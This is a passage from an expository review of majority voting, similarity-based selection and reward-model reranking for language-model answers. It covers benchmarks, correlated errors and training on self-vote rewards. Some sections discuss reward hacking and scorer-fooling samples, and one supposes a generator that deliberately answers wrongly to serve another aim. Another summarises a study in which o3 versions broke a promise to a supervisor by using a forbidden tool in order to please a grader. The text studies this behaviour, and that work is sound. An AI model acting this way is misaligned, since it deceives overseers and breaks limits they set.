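where p is an adjustable exponent, not a probability. With p = 0 every sample has one vote, and with a very large p the most confident sample decides alone. With eight samples and p = 1, an answer at ranks 1, 3 and 4 gets 8 + 6 + 5 = 19 votes and beats an answer at ranks 5 to 8, which gets 10. Majority of the bests uses nearly the same weights. When m is much smaller than N, it is close to Borda voting by the scorer's ranking with p = m − 1.

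The table shows several ways of using self-certainty on MATH.

| Rule | 8 samples | 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Highest average confidence | 46.9% | 32.9% |
| Highest total confidence | 59.1% | 63.5% |
| Borda voting, p = 0.5 | 59.1% | 63.7% |
| Borda voting, p = 1.2 | 58.9% | 64.1% |

The gains over majority voting were at most 0.7 points, and the best p depended on the number of samples. Choosing p after seeing the test results makes the gains look slightly larger than they would be on new questions. With p = 2, accuracy at 64 samples fell to 60.0%, below majority voting. In a single trial with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Borda voting with p = 1.2 scored 88.1% on medium-difficulty MATH problems, compared with 87.6% for majority voting.

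Using confidence reintroduces a score that can mislead. Kang and colleagues warn that some samples have spuriously high confidence, and the second row of the table shows the effect. Averaging ignores how many samples support an answer, so one overconfident sample can determine the result, and a larger batch is more likely to contain one. With 64 samples, averaging was less accurate than a single sample, which scored 49.1%.

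Under Borda voting, an answer that makes up a small share of the samples can get at most about p + 1 times that share of the votes, however high the generator's confidence score. With p = 1.2, an answer in 1% of samples gets no more than 2.2% of the votes.

The limit gives less protection against common mistakes, and a generator may well be confident in a mistake it makes often. Suppose that on Question A, the most common wrong answer appears in 25% of the samples, and these rank highest in confidence, followed by the correct samples. With p = 1.2 and many samples, the wrong answer gets 47% of the votes and the correct answer 43%, so Borda voting gets the question wrong where majority voting would get it right. With p = 0.3, the correct answer wins by 43% to 31%.

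## Tasks where answers cannot simply be counted

Majority voting works only when a program can tell whether two answers match. Numbers are easier to compare than formulas inside sentences, actions on a web page or code, and there is no agreed definition of a match for essays.

### Vote splitting

Vote splitting occurs when samples that mean the same thing count as different answers. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) gives an example from GPQA, a question about how fast a particle's spin oscillates after a magnetic field changes direction. The correct answer is γB. Six of ten samples gave this answer, but each wrote it differently, some spelling out "gamma" and some adding stray text at the end. The four wrong samples also differed from one another, so the vote was a ten-way tie.

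Splitting votes between forms of the same answer sometimes helps by accident. On Question B, the common wrong answer takes 45% of the samples and the correct one 30%. If the wrong answer came in two equally common forms, each would get 22.5% and the correct answer would win. Merging the two forms would make the wrong answer win again.

Free text is the extreme case because two essays almost never match word for word. Each essay therefore gets one vote, and the winner depends entirely on how the program breaks ties.

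### Voting on a web agent's next action

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had such an agent sample several candidate actions at every step and carry out the most common one. They tested it on 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite and 300 longer ones from Online-Mind2Web, which uses real websites.

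| Candidates per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

On Online-Mind2Web, the success rate fell by a third while tokens per task rose from 169,000 to 3.6 million. These figures come from a single run, and a language model graded the attempts.

Lee and colleagues think vote splitting is the likely cause, because many candidate actions had similar meanings but different wording. However, their system already used a language model to merge equivalent actions before counting. Some splitting probably remained, since the model was instructed to keep actions separate when in doubt. In a test on a third set of tasks, merging raised success by only 1.2 points with eight candidates and 0.3 points with 16.

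Voting could also fail on long tasks even when the vote isn't split, because one step where the most common action is wrong can ruin the whole attempt. Suppose a task depends on two independent decisions, one like Question A and one like Question B. An agent that samples once per step succeeds 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% of the time, compared with about 0.97 × 0.04 = 4% if it takes 100 votes per step.

The researchers also replaced the vote with a judge, which read the page and the earlier actions before choosing among the candidates. With five candidates, this raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4% and used 8% more tokens. On WebArena-Lite, the gain was only 0.4 points. In one failed task on that benchmark, the agent had to find meat substitutes in an online shop. Nine of the ten candidates were to scroll down, which was correct, but the judge chose to click on "Pantry Staples".

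The best results came from following the vote when candidates largely agreed and calling the judge when they didn't. This method reached 32.0% on Online-Mind2Web and 47.9% on WebArena-Lite, although the researchers chose the disagreement threshold using the same tasks.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic clustering groups answers with similar meanings and then chooses one from the largest group. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) uses a typical version. A small model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for texts with similar meanings. A program then compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

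Each answer starts as its own group, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest groups. It then finds the largest jump in merge distance and undoes the merges after that jump. If five answers merge at distances of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.45, the program undoes the last merge and leaves two groups. It returns the answer in the larger group that is most similar to the others on average.

If the cut-off is too loose, different answers end up in the same group, and if it is too strict, paraphrases still split the vote. Ahmed and Elafifi warn that embeddings can also make answers with the same template but different content look equivalent.

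### Choosing the most typical answer

Minimum Bayes risk decoding needs no groups. It returns the sample yᵢ with the highest total similarity to the other samples,

score(yᵢ) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ similarity(yᵢ, yⱼ).

The name comes from treating the other samples as possible correct answers and choosing the answer with the lowest expected error. If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the rule is majority voting.

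When each sample is scored by its total similarity to the others, partial similarity between answers can make the most common one lose. Suppose four of ten samples give answer X, three give Y and three give Z. Y and Z have a similarity of 0.8, and neither resembles X. Each X scores 3, while each Y or Z scores 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4, so X loses. This is useful if Y and Z are paraphrases, but not if they are different answers with similar wording.

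*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) measures how similar two texts are by the share of words, word pairs and word triples they have in common. It repeatedly divides the samples into two groups and keeps the larger one until no clear division remains, then returns the text most similar to the rest of its group. The table shows results for a Llama model.

| Selection rule | Mathematics | News summaries (ROUGE-1) |
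|---|---|---|
| One sample | 38.8% | 34.0 |
| ModeX, 16 samples | 49.3% | 35.8 |
| Reward model, 16 samples | 63.0% | 35.7 |

The reward model was far better on mathematics and about as good on summaries. But the summaries were scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so the score may favour a method that also selects by shared words. The result doesn't show which summaries readers would prefer.

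The radial consensus score, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in April 2026, applies the same idea to short final answers. It scales each answer's embedding uᵢ to length one, averages the embeddings to get a centre c, and returns the answer closest to c. Since

‖uᵢ − c‖² = 1 + ‖c‖² − 2uᵢ·c,

the closest answer is the one with the largest uᵢ·c, which is its average cosine similarity to all the samples. The method is therefore minimum Bayes risk decoding with cosine similarity, but it compares each answer only with the centre instead of with every other answer. Other versions weight the average by each answer's frequency, its similarity to the others or the generator's own probabilities.

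With ten samples from Qwen2.5-3B, the unweighted version averaged 57.0% over five test sets, compared with 51.6% for voting and 53.8% for a single greedy answer. With Llama-3.2-3B, the unweighted version scored 56.7%, compared with 53.6% for voting and 58.3% for the greedy answer. Only the version weighted by the generator's probabilities scored higher than the greedy answer, at 60.2%.

Part of the advantage over voting may come from messy samples. On GSM8K, where answers are plain numbers, voting with Qwen2.5-3B scored 52.8%, compared with 65.0% for one greedy answer, although voting normally beats greedy decoding on this test. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1 and kept empty and malformed outputs, and the γB example shows stray text left in the extracted answers. Cleaner extraction might have recovered some of the gain without an embedding.

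If most samples make similar errors, the centre lies close to those errors and the method fails as voting does. Embedding whole solutions instead of final answers lowered accuracy, because shared wording made right and wrong solutions look alike.

### Asking a model which answer is most consistent

Universal self-consistency uses a language model instead of a similarity formula to choose among the samples. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, 2023) put all the samples into one prompt and asked the generator to select the one most consistent with the rest. This can work even when no two answers match. In one example, every sample gave a different list of names, and the model chose the list whose names appeared most often in the others.

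With eight samples from PaLM 2-L, the method almost matched majority voting, scoring 90.2% against 90.4% on GSM8K and 37.4% against 37.9% on MATH. It also worked on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where exact voting could not be used. There, 67.7% of the answers it selected were truthful, compared with 62.1% for greedy decoding.

The model's choice can be wrong even when the samples agree. Accuracy on GSM8K fell when Chen and colleagues went from eight samples to 16. They suggest that the model had trouble with the longer prompt and with counting. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a model compared solutions to a math problem step by step but, when given programs, named the most consistent one without working through any comparison. Small models do even worse. Ahmed and Elafifi found that on 50 MATH problems, Qwen2.5-3B's choice among 16 samples was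 12 points less accurate than a single sample.

### Comparing what programs do

Two programs can look different and still do the same thing, so a system can compare sampled programs by their outputs on the same test inputs. It does not need to know which outputs are correct. The method in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) groups programs whose outputs match on every input. It returns a program from the largest group, or no answer if that group is too small.

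Requiring outputs to match on every input can split the vote between programs that differ on one unusual input. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each program one point whenever its output on an input matches another program's. Suppose five programs produce these outputs on three inputs.

| Program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
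| P1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| P2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| P3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| P4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| P5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Exact grouping selects P4 or P5, the only two whose outputs match on every input. Counting points selects P1, which agrees with P2 on two inputs and with P3 on two. Counting points is minimum Bayes risk decoding with matching outputs as the similarity measure.

Launer and colleagues tested the rule on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, sampling 64 programs per problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The rule raised accuracy from 30.8% for a single program to 41.2%, and coverage was 48.9%. They used the benchmark's own test inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rule works with inputs that a model has to invent.

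Invented inputs can seriously weaken a vote among programs. Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, tested Gemini models on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks. A strict vote, which discarded any program that crashed on any input, scored between 43.9% and 77.4%, while taking the first program with valid syntax scored between 90.9% and 97.0%. A correct program may crash on an input outside the task's intended range, so one bad input can remove most of the correct programs.

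Three looser rules avoided this problem and scored within about two points of one another. The choice of inputs mattered more. With Gemini 3 Flash, the rules scored about 86% using only the examples in the task description. They scored about 97% when a language model first listed kinds of input, such as an empty list or a list with duplicates, and then wrote several of each. Even so, the best rule beat the first valid program by at most 2.4 points, because these tasks left little room for improvement.

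Good test inputs cannot get a correct program selected if the generator rarely produces it. *Test-Time Self-Play* sorted harder programming problems by how the group of correct programs ranked in size among the generator's outputs. Launer and colleagues' rule worked best when the correct group was the largest. Its accuracy dropped sharply when that group was second, and it could not find the correct solution when the group was third or lower.

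### When open-ended samples barely differ

Ahmed and Elafifi's main experiment tested whether agreement among samples could improve small models' answers to open-ended prompts. They used three models with two to three billion parameters and drew up to 64 samples for each of 120 prompts, such as requests for ideas or creative writing. Semantic clustering chose an answer, and a separate judge then rated it from 1 to 10.

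Qwen2.5-3B had the largest average gain over a single sample, at 0.30 points. On 50 math problems, the same procedure raised that model's accuracy from about 59% to 74%.

The researchers attribute the difference to a lack of variety. On a typical open-ended prompt, 97% of Qwen's samples fell into one group. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" began the same way and differed only in the factors they listed. In the version of Qwen without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, only 38% of samples fell into the largest group, but the answers were much worse, so voting over them did not help. Raising the tuned model's temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered quality by 0.81 points, and selection then added only about 0.17.

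Answers grouped together as similar can still differ in quality. Two answers about buying a horse may have nearly identical embeddings even if only one mentions the cost of a stable. The study did not test a reward model on the same samples, so it does not show how much a good scorer could have improved the results.

### Why scorers remain the usual choice for writing and long work

Correct solutions to a math problem share a final answer, but good responses to a request for a speech may have little in common. The most typical speech among the samples may avoid unusual mistakes but is unlikely to contain an unusually good idea.

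Suppose the quality of 16 replies follows a bell curve and is unrelated to how typical each reply is. Choosing the most typical reply is then no better on average than choosing at random. Choosing the reply that a perfect scorer rates highest would raise quality by about 1.8 standard deviations. The gain would be about 1.2 if the scorer's errors were independent of quality and varied as much as quality does. Real reward models also have systematic flaws, such as a preference for length, which reduce this advantage.

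In one experiment, Chen and colleagues asked PaLM 2-L to choose the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one. On government reports, this raised ROUGE-1 from 40.2 to 42.4, a larger gain than the 1.4 points that choosing by consistency had added over greedy decoding. The best criterion depends on the task, though, since the most detailed reply to a simple question may be too long.

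Two long reports may agree on their main conclusion but differ in hundreds of other details, so the report most similar to the rest may still contain a serious error. A judge can check individual claims against source files, and this helped more than voting in the office tasks that Zhang, Han and colleagues studied.

Selecting by agreement can also narrow the range of views people see. Ahmed and Elafifi warn that on questions where reasonable people differ, it systematically discards minority answers, and users cannot tell that it has done so.

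## Whether voting is harder to game than a score

The main reason to expect voting to be harder to game than a score is that it discards rare mistakes along with other minority answers. A flaw has to be common among the samples to win the vote, and voting can move the chosen answers only a limited distance from what the generator usually writes. Neither of these limits guarantees that the winning answer is correct.

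### A flaw must be common to win

On Question A with 1% fooling samples, best-of-100 is right 37% of the time, and a vote over 100 samples is right about 97% of the time. In the vote, a fooling sample counts the same as any other wrong answer.

Replacing one sample with another can take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, so k replacements narrow the lead by at most 2k. With 100 samples on Question A, the correct answer leads by 15 votes on average, and overturning that lead takes eight replacements. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) starts from the case of a single replacement, which can change the result only if the vote is nearly tied. That limit holds even if the samples are not independent. In best-of-n, one replacement can change the result at any n if the new sample gets the highest score.

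Suppose a flaw in the generator makes a share f of its samples end in one particular wrong answer. The share needed for that answer to win the vote depends on which samples the flaw replaces. If it turns correct samples into the most common wrong answer, the vote flips once f exceeds half the vote gap, which is 7.5% on Question A. If it replaces samples of every kind with an answer the generator never gave before, that answer wins only when f exceeds 0.40(1 − f), or about 29%. Neither threshold changes as n grows, whereas the threshold for best-of-n is roughly 1/n.

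Scorers tend to fail on unusual replies, as Sriraman and Block also argue, but a large vote almost never returns such a reply, even a correct one.

Voting also offers little protection on close questions. If the correct answer leads by only two percentage points, a flaw that moves 1% of the samples from the correct answer to the runner-up will tie the vote.

### How far voting can move the answers

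Voting's divergence from the generator has a simple limit. As n grows, the vote returns the modal answer with probability 1 and every other answer with probability 0. Only one term of the sum Σ q log(q/p) is then left:

KL → 1 × log(1/p) = log(1/p),

where p is the generator's probability of giving the modal answer. On Question A, p is 0.40 and the limit is log 2.5, or 0.92 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence is already about 0.8 at 100 samples, and it levels off at 0.92 however many more the system draws. The bound for best-of-n, which *Helping or Herding?* (2023) also uses, is 3.6 nats at 100 samples and keeps growing.

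The 0.92 figure is for final answers, and the 3.6 figure is for whole solutions. But voting has the same limit for whole solutions if the system shows a random one from those that reached the winning answer. Each solution that ends in the modal answer becomes 1/0.40 = 2.5 times as likely as before, so the divergence is again log 2.5. Best-of-100 can make a solution up to 100 times as likely.

Voting has the smallest divergence of any rule that always settles on one answer, because it picks the generator's most probable answer. If a scorer settles on an answer that the generator gives 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

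The limit for voting isn't always small. If the generator's answers are so scattered that the most common one has a probability of 2%, the limit is log 50, or 3.9, which is more than the bound for best-of-100. A small limit also doesn't mean that the chosen answer is correct. On Question B, the most common answer has a probability of 0.45, so the limit is only 0.80, but that answer is wrong.

### Robustness and accuracy

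Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking during selection as a fall in true quality while the proxy score and the divergence from the generator keep rising. Voting on Question B fits this definition, with an answer's popularity as the proxy. As the number of samples grows from ten to 100, the vote settles on the more popular answer, the divergence rises towards 0.80, and accuracy falls from 29% to 4%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this anti-scaling.

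The next table compares voting with a scorer that is perfect apart from 1% fooling samples.

| Samples | Question A, voting | Question A, best-of-n | Question B, voting | Question B, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 29% | 88% |
| 100 | 97% | 37% | 4% | 37% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

With ten samples, the flawed scorer is much better on both questions. With 100, voting is much better on Question A, but the scorer is still better on Question B, even though its accuracy has fallen by more than half. Voting's robustness to rare flaws is therefore an advantage only if there are enough samples for those flaws to matter and the most common answer is correct.

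### Agreement as a proxy for truth

Voting relies on wrong samples giving different answers. A shared misconception can lead many of them to the same wrong answer, and drawing more samples then makes that answer look more certain. After 100 typical samples on Question B, the common wrong answer leads by 45 votes to 30. The stopping test that Aggarwal and colleagues introduced would give a 96% probability that the wrong answer is the more common one, and a probability above 99.99% after 1,000 samples. It would be a mistake to read these figures as the probability that the answer is correct.

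*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how well agreement predicts correctness. Fifty-three participants from a graduate computer science course drew 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 at a time. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so samples rarely agree by chance, while GPQA questions have only four options.

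The largest model's samples agreed with each other most often, but it was no more accurate. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and 48% of these high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often, but it was slightly more accurate. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the share of its high-agreement answers that were wrong from 39% to 28%.

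Strong agreement can even be a bad sign. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew about 64 samples from each of two small models on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. On the questions with the highest agreement, the vote was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama did better on the questions where its samples agreed least. Its 28.6% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, however, so its results are weak evidence about stronger models.

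Voting over 64 samples lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger. Bahuguna also tried stopping after eight samples if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise voting over 64. This used 37% fewer samples for Qwen and 29% fewer for Llama, but accuracy was almost the same as with 64 votes on every question. Agreement did not identify the questions on which voting lowered accuracy.

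Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they repeat many of the remaining ones consistently. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it or reordering the options, with three versions of each alteration. Consistency, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at least 0.8 for 60% of the wrong answers. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

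Consistent answers were still wrong less often than inconsistent ones, about 6% of the time compared with 34%, based on the researchers' counts. Keeping only the consistent answers would cut the error rate by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. Most of the tests changed the question instead of sampling the same prompt repeatedly, so these figures do not directly measure how well majority voting would work.

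In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. On science and trivia questions, these errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as models grew from one billion to 72 billion parameters, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. Voting can correct only the errors that vary, so a larger share of the bigger models' errors are ones it can't correct. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, though, and at a higher temperature some of the unanimous answers would probably have varied.

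### Voting across different models

A vote among different models can correct a mistake that one model repeats, as long as most of the others don't share it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

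Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But on the second leaderboard, the rate was also 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture and 6.6 points higher for models from the same company. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers allowed for these factors, so choosing the best model from each of several companies may not provide much variety.

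Faulty answer keys can make models look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same option. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, but they show that near-unanimity among models can also be a sign of a mistake in the test.

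Researchers often express the cost of shared errors as an effective number of voters,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 draws from different models are worth only about 1.65 independent ones.

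This formula can mislead when applied to repeated samples from one model, because those samples are independent draws once the question is fixed. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that their errors look correlated across a test because some questions are harder than others. The draws are equally independent on Questions A and B, although voting succeeds on one and fails on the other.

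*Odds Law* gives the matching result for votes between two answers. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that shared circumstances push the typical voter's accuracy below one half. Extra voters cannot help in those circumstances. If they never arise, correlation between voters only means that more votes are needed for the same reliability.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates how large this remaining error might be, using error correlations measured between open models of different families. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a vote with unlimited voters would still have 21% to 90% of a single voter's error over most of the measured range. The error rate would fall from 20% to between 4% and 18%.

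A shared error may not be visible in the votes. In simulations from *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time. All 14 are wrong on about one question in 20 million if their errors are independent, but on about one in 66 if the hidden variables that determine their answers have a correlation of 0.5.

Real panels can do worse than their best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. The vote also gave weaker models the same weight as the best one, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

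Giving each family of models a single vote can reduce the overlap. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes this for models that answer questions about images. If five of nine models come from one family and share a mistake, they outvote the other four. With one vote per family, the mistake loses four to one if the other models come from four different families. The benefit disappears if every family has the same number of models.

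Giving copies of one model different instructions is less promising. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) assigned each voter a different reasoning strategy on competition mathematics, but this did not fix the problem of shared errors. Similarly, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that varied prompts did not consistently improve voting on MATH.

### When the generator casts every vote

A vote over samples from one generator has no outside check. If the generator is biased towards an answer, voting makes that answer more likely to win, as it does on Question B. The same would be true if the generator deliberately gave wrong answers to some questions to serve another aim. Its samples could all give the same wrong answer without communicating, because the same model would be producing each one from the same prompt and with the same aim.

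Suppose such a generator can write a solution that fools the scorer whenever it tries. If it tries in 5% of its samples, best-of-100 returns one of these solutions 99% of the time, while a vote on Question A is usually unaffected. If it tries in every sample and always gives the same wrong answer, the vote returns that answer every time. The scorer also fails in this example, but a real scorer might recognise some of the wrong solutions. Voting is therefore safer against occasional bad samples, but of the two, only a separately built scorer offers any protection against a generator that is consistently wrong.

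Experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that a second model can provide such a check. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The researchers used this difference to detect errors by having a second model read the first model's answer and training a small network on the second model's internal activations to predict whether the answer was wrong.

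A network that used only Llama-3.1-8B's own activations detected the model's self-consistent errors on science questions with an AUC of 0.79. Adding activations from Qwen2.5-14B raised this to 0.87. A measure of disagreement among Llama's samples scored 0.46, slightly worse than chance, which was almost inevitable because the researchers chose errors on which the samples agreed. Still, the comparison shows why an outside model can help detect errors that extra votes would miss.

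An outside scorer does not help if it makes the same mistake as the model it scores. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one, so it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared some consistent errors, but far from all. On 4,264 altered questions that both models answered, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found 159 consistent errors in common, 3.5 times as many as they would expect if the models failed independently. A scorer from another company would probably catch some of a generator's repeated mistakes, but could not be relied on to catch them all.

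### Generators trained to please a grader

Developers train many generators with reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader rewards some outputs more than others. A generator may learn to aim for the grader's approval instead of what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

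The researchers trained copies of each version of the model on invented documents about what the grader rewards. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, while others described the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish its coding task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

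Højmark and colleagues did not test voting or reranking, but their percentages allow an estimate of how voting could affect grader-pleasing. If a system sampled the decision five times independently and followed the majority, the late version would break its promise 98% of the time instead of 87% under the first belief, and less than 1% instead of 9% under the second. The early version's rate would fall from 40% to 32%. Voting makes grader-pleasing rarer when it appears in fewer than half of the samples and more common when it appears in more than half.

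Reranking is more vulnerable than voting to a generator that only occasionally writes solutions that fool the scorer. Suppose training raised the share of fooling samples on Question A from 1% to 10%, while the correct share stayed at 40%. Best-of-n accuracy would then peak at about 60% with three samples, instead of 91% with eight. Voting would be unaffected unless the extra fooling samples made a wrong answer more common than the correct one. A scorer that differs from the grader used in training might not be fooled by some of these solutions, because the generator would have learned to fool that grader.

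A model's tendency to please graders does not necessarily make its samples worse on mathematics problems. If the grader checks final answers against a reliable key, the model can please it only by answering correctly. Both voting and reranking are at greater risk when the grader rewards something that only looks like success, or when the reward is for agreement among samples. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model trained to match the majority of its own samples learned to answer 0 to every problem.

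## What happens when the vote becomes a training reward

Majority voting resists rare flaws because the generator stays the same while a program counts its answers. Training on the vote removes this protection, because a generator rewarded for agreeing with its own majority can increase its reward by making its samples more alike, whether or not they are correct.

### From a vote to a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call this kind of training test-time reinforcement learning. It needs questions but no answer key, so developers can run it on the test questions themselves. Each round has four steps:

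1. The generator writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and treats the most common one as the label.
3. Solutions that end in the label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.

To save computation, the researchers used only 32 of the 64 solutions in the last step. The algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for the same question, so the generator learns nothing from a question on which all the solutions agree. The labels can also change in the next round because it samples from the updated generator.

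In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect of this training on a single question. If each round ran to completion against a fixed label, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the generator at the start of the round, it would multiply the generator's odds of giving that label by e^(1/β), or about 2.7 if β = 1. Real updates also raise the odds, but by less.

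| Completed rounds | Question A, correct answer | Question B, common wrong answer | Question B, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 69% | 17% |
| 2 | 83% | 86% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 94% | 3% |

He and colleagues proved that the generator ends up always giving its initial majority answer if the majority never changes and every update makes it more likely. On Question A, a single sample then becomes as good as a large vote. On Question B, the correct answer gradually disappears: ten samples contained it 97% of the time before training, but only 27% after three rounds. Selecting by vote without training also gets Question B wrong, but it leaves the correct samples in the pool, where a scorer could still find them.

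### Gains beyond the original vote

Zuo and colleagues trained models separately on the questions from each test set. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-sample accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA. Llama-3.1-8B gained less, rising from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

Some trained models did better than a vote over the original model's samples. On a set of AMC problems, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above its initial vote over 16 samples. Strengthening each question's initial majority answer could not have produced this gain, so training on some questions must have improved the answers to others.

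He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority-vote labels were wrong, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

Part of the improvement probably came from learning to finish a solution and state an answer, which even wrong labels can teach. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of the five levels of MATH-500 and 36.3% on the third level, so difficulty was not its main obstacle. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens out of a permitted 3,072. After training on that level, they averaged 624 tokens and the model scored 71.2%.

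Zuo and colleagues give another reason, which they call a "lucky hit", why wrong labels may do limited harm. When the label is wrong, a wrong solution still correctly gets a reward of 0 as long as its answer differs from the label. When training on AIME 2024 began, 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's most common answer made up 16.6% of its samples, so most wrong answers differed from the label.

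The 92% is less impressive than it looks because the untrained model was right only about 13% of the time. Giving every solution a reward of 0 would have been correct for about 87% of them and taught the model nothing. When a label is wrong, only wrong solutions earn a reward. On Question B, the common mistake gets 1 and the correct answer gets 0, so 75% of the rewards are wrong.

### Collapse onto one answer

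Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested nearly the same method on larger sets of questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 solutions per question and measured its accuracy on separate exams. When the training problems came from MATH or past AIME exams, the model did about as well as one trained on the true answers.

On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 competition problems, accuracy rose for the first 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model responded to every question with incoherent text and the answer 1. Training on MATH also collapsed if it continued for more than two passes through the problems.

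When the majority vote is the training reward, a model that answers 1 to every question earns the maximum reward because all its samples agree. Voting over a fixed generator's samples could not cause this behavior, since the vote returns 1 only where 1 is already the most common answer.

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) argues that every question ends up with the same answer because some parameters affect many questions at once. Strengthening each question's own majority doesn't explain this result. A parameter that pushes every answer towards 1 can change at every step, while a parameter specific to one question changes only when that question comes up, which happens less often in a larger training set. If questions stay unsettled for long enough, a small random push towards one answer can grow until it overrides their separate majorities.

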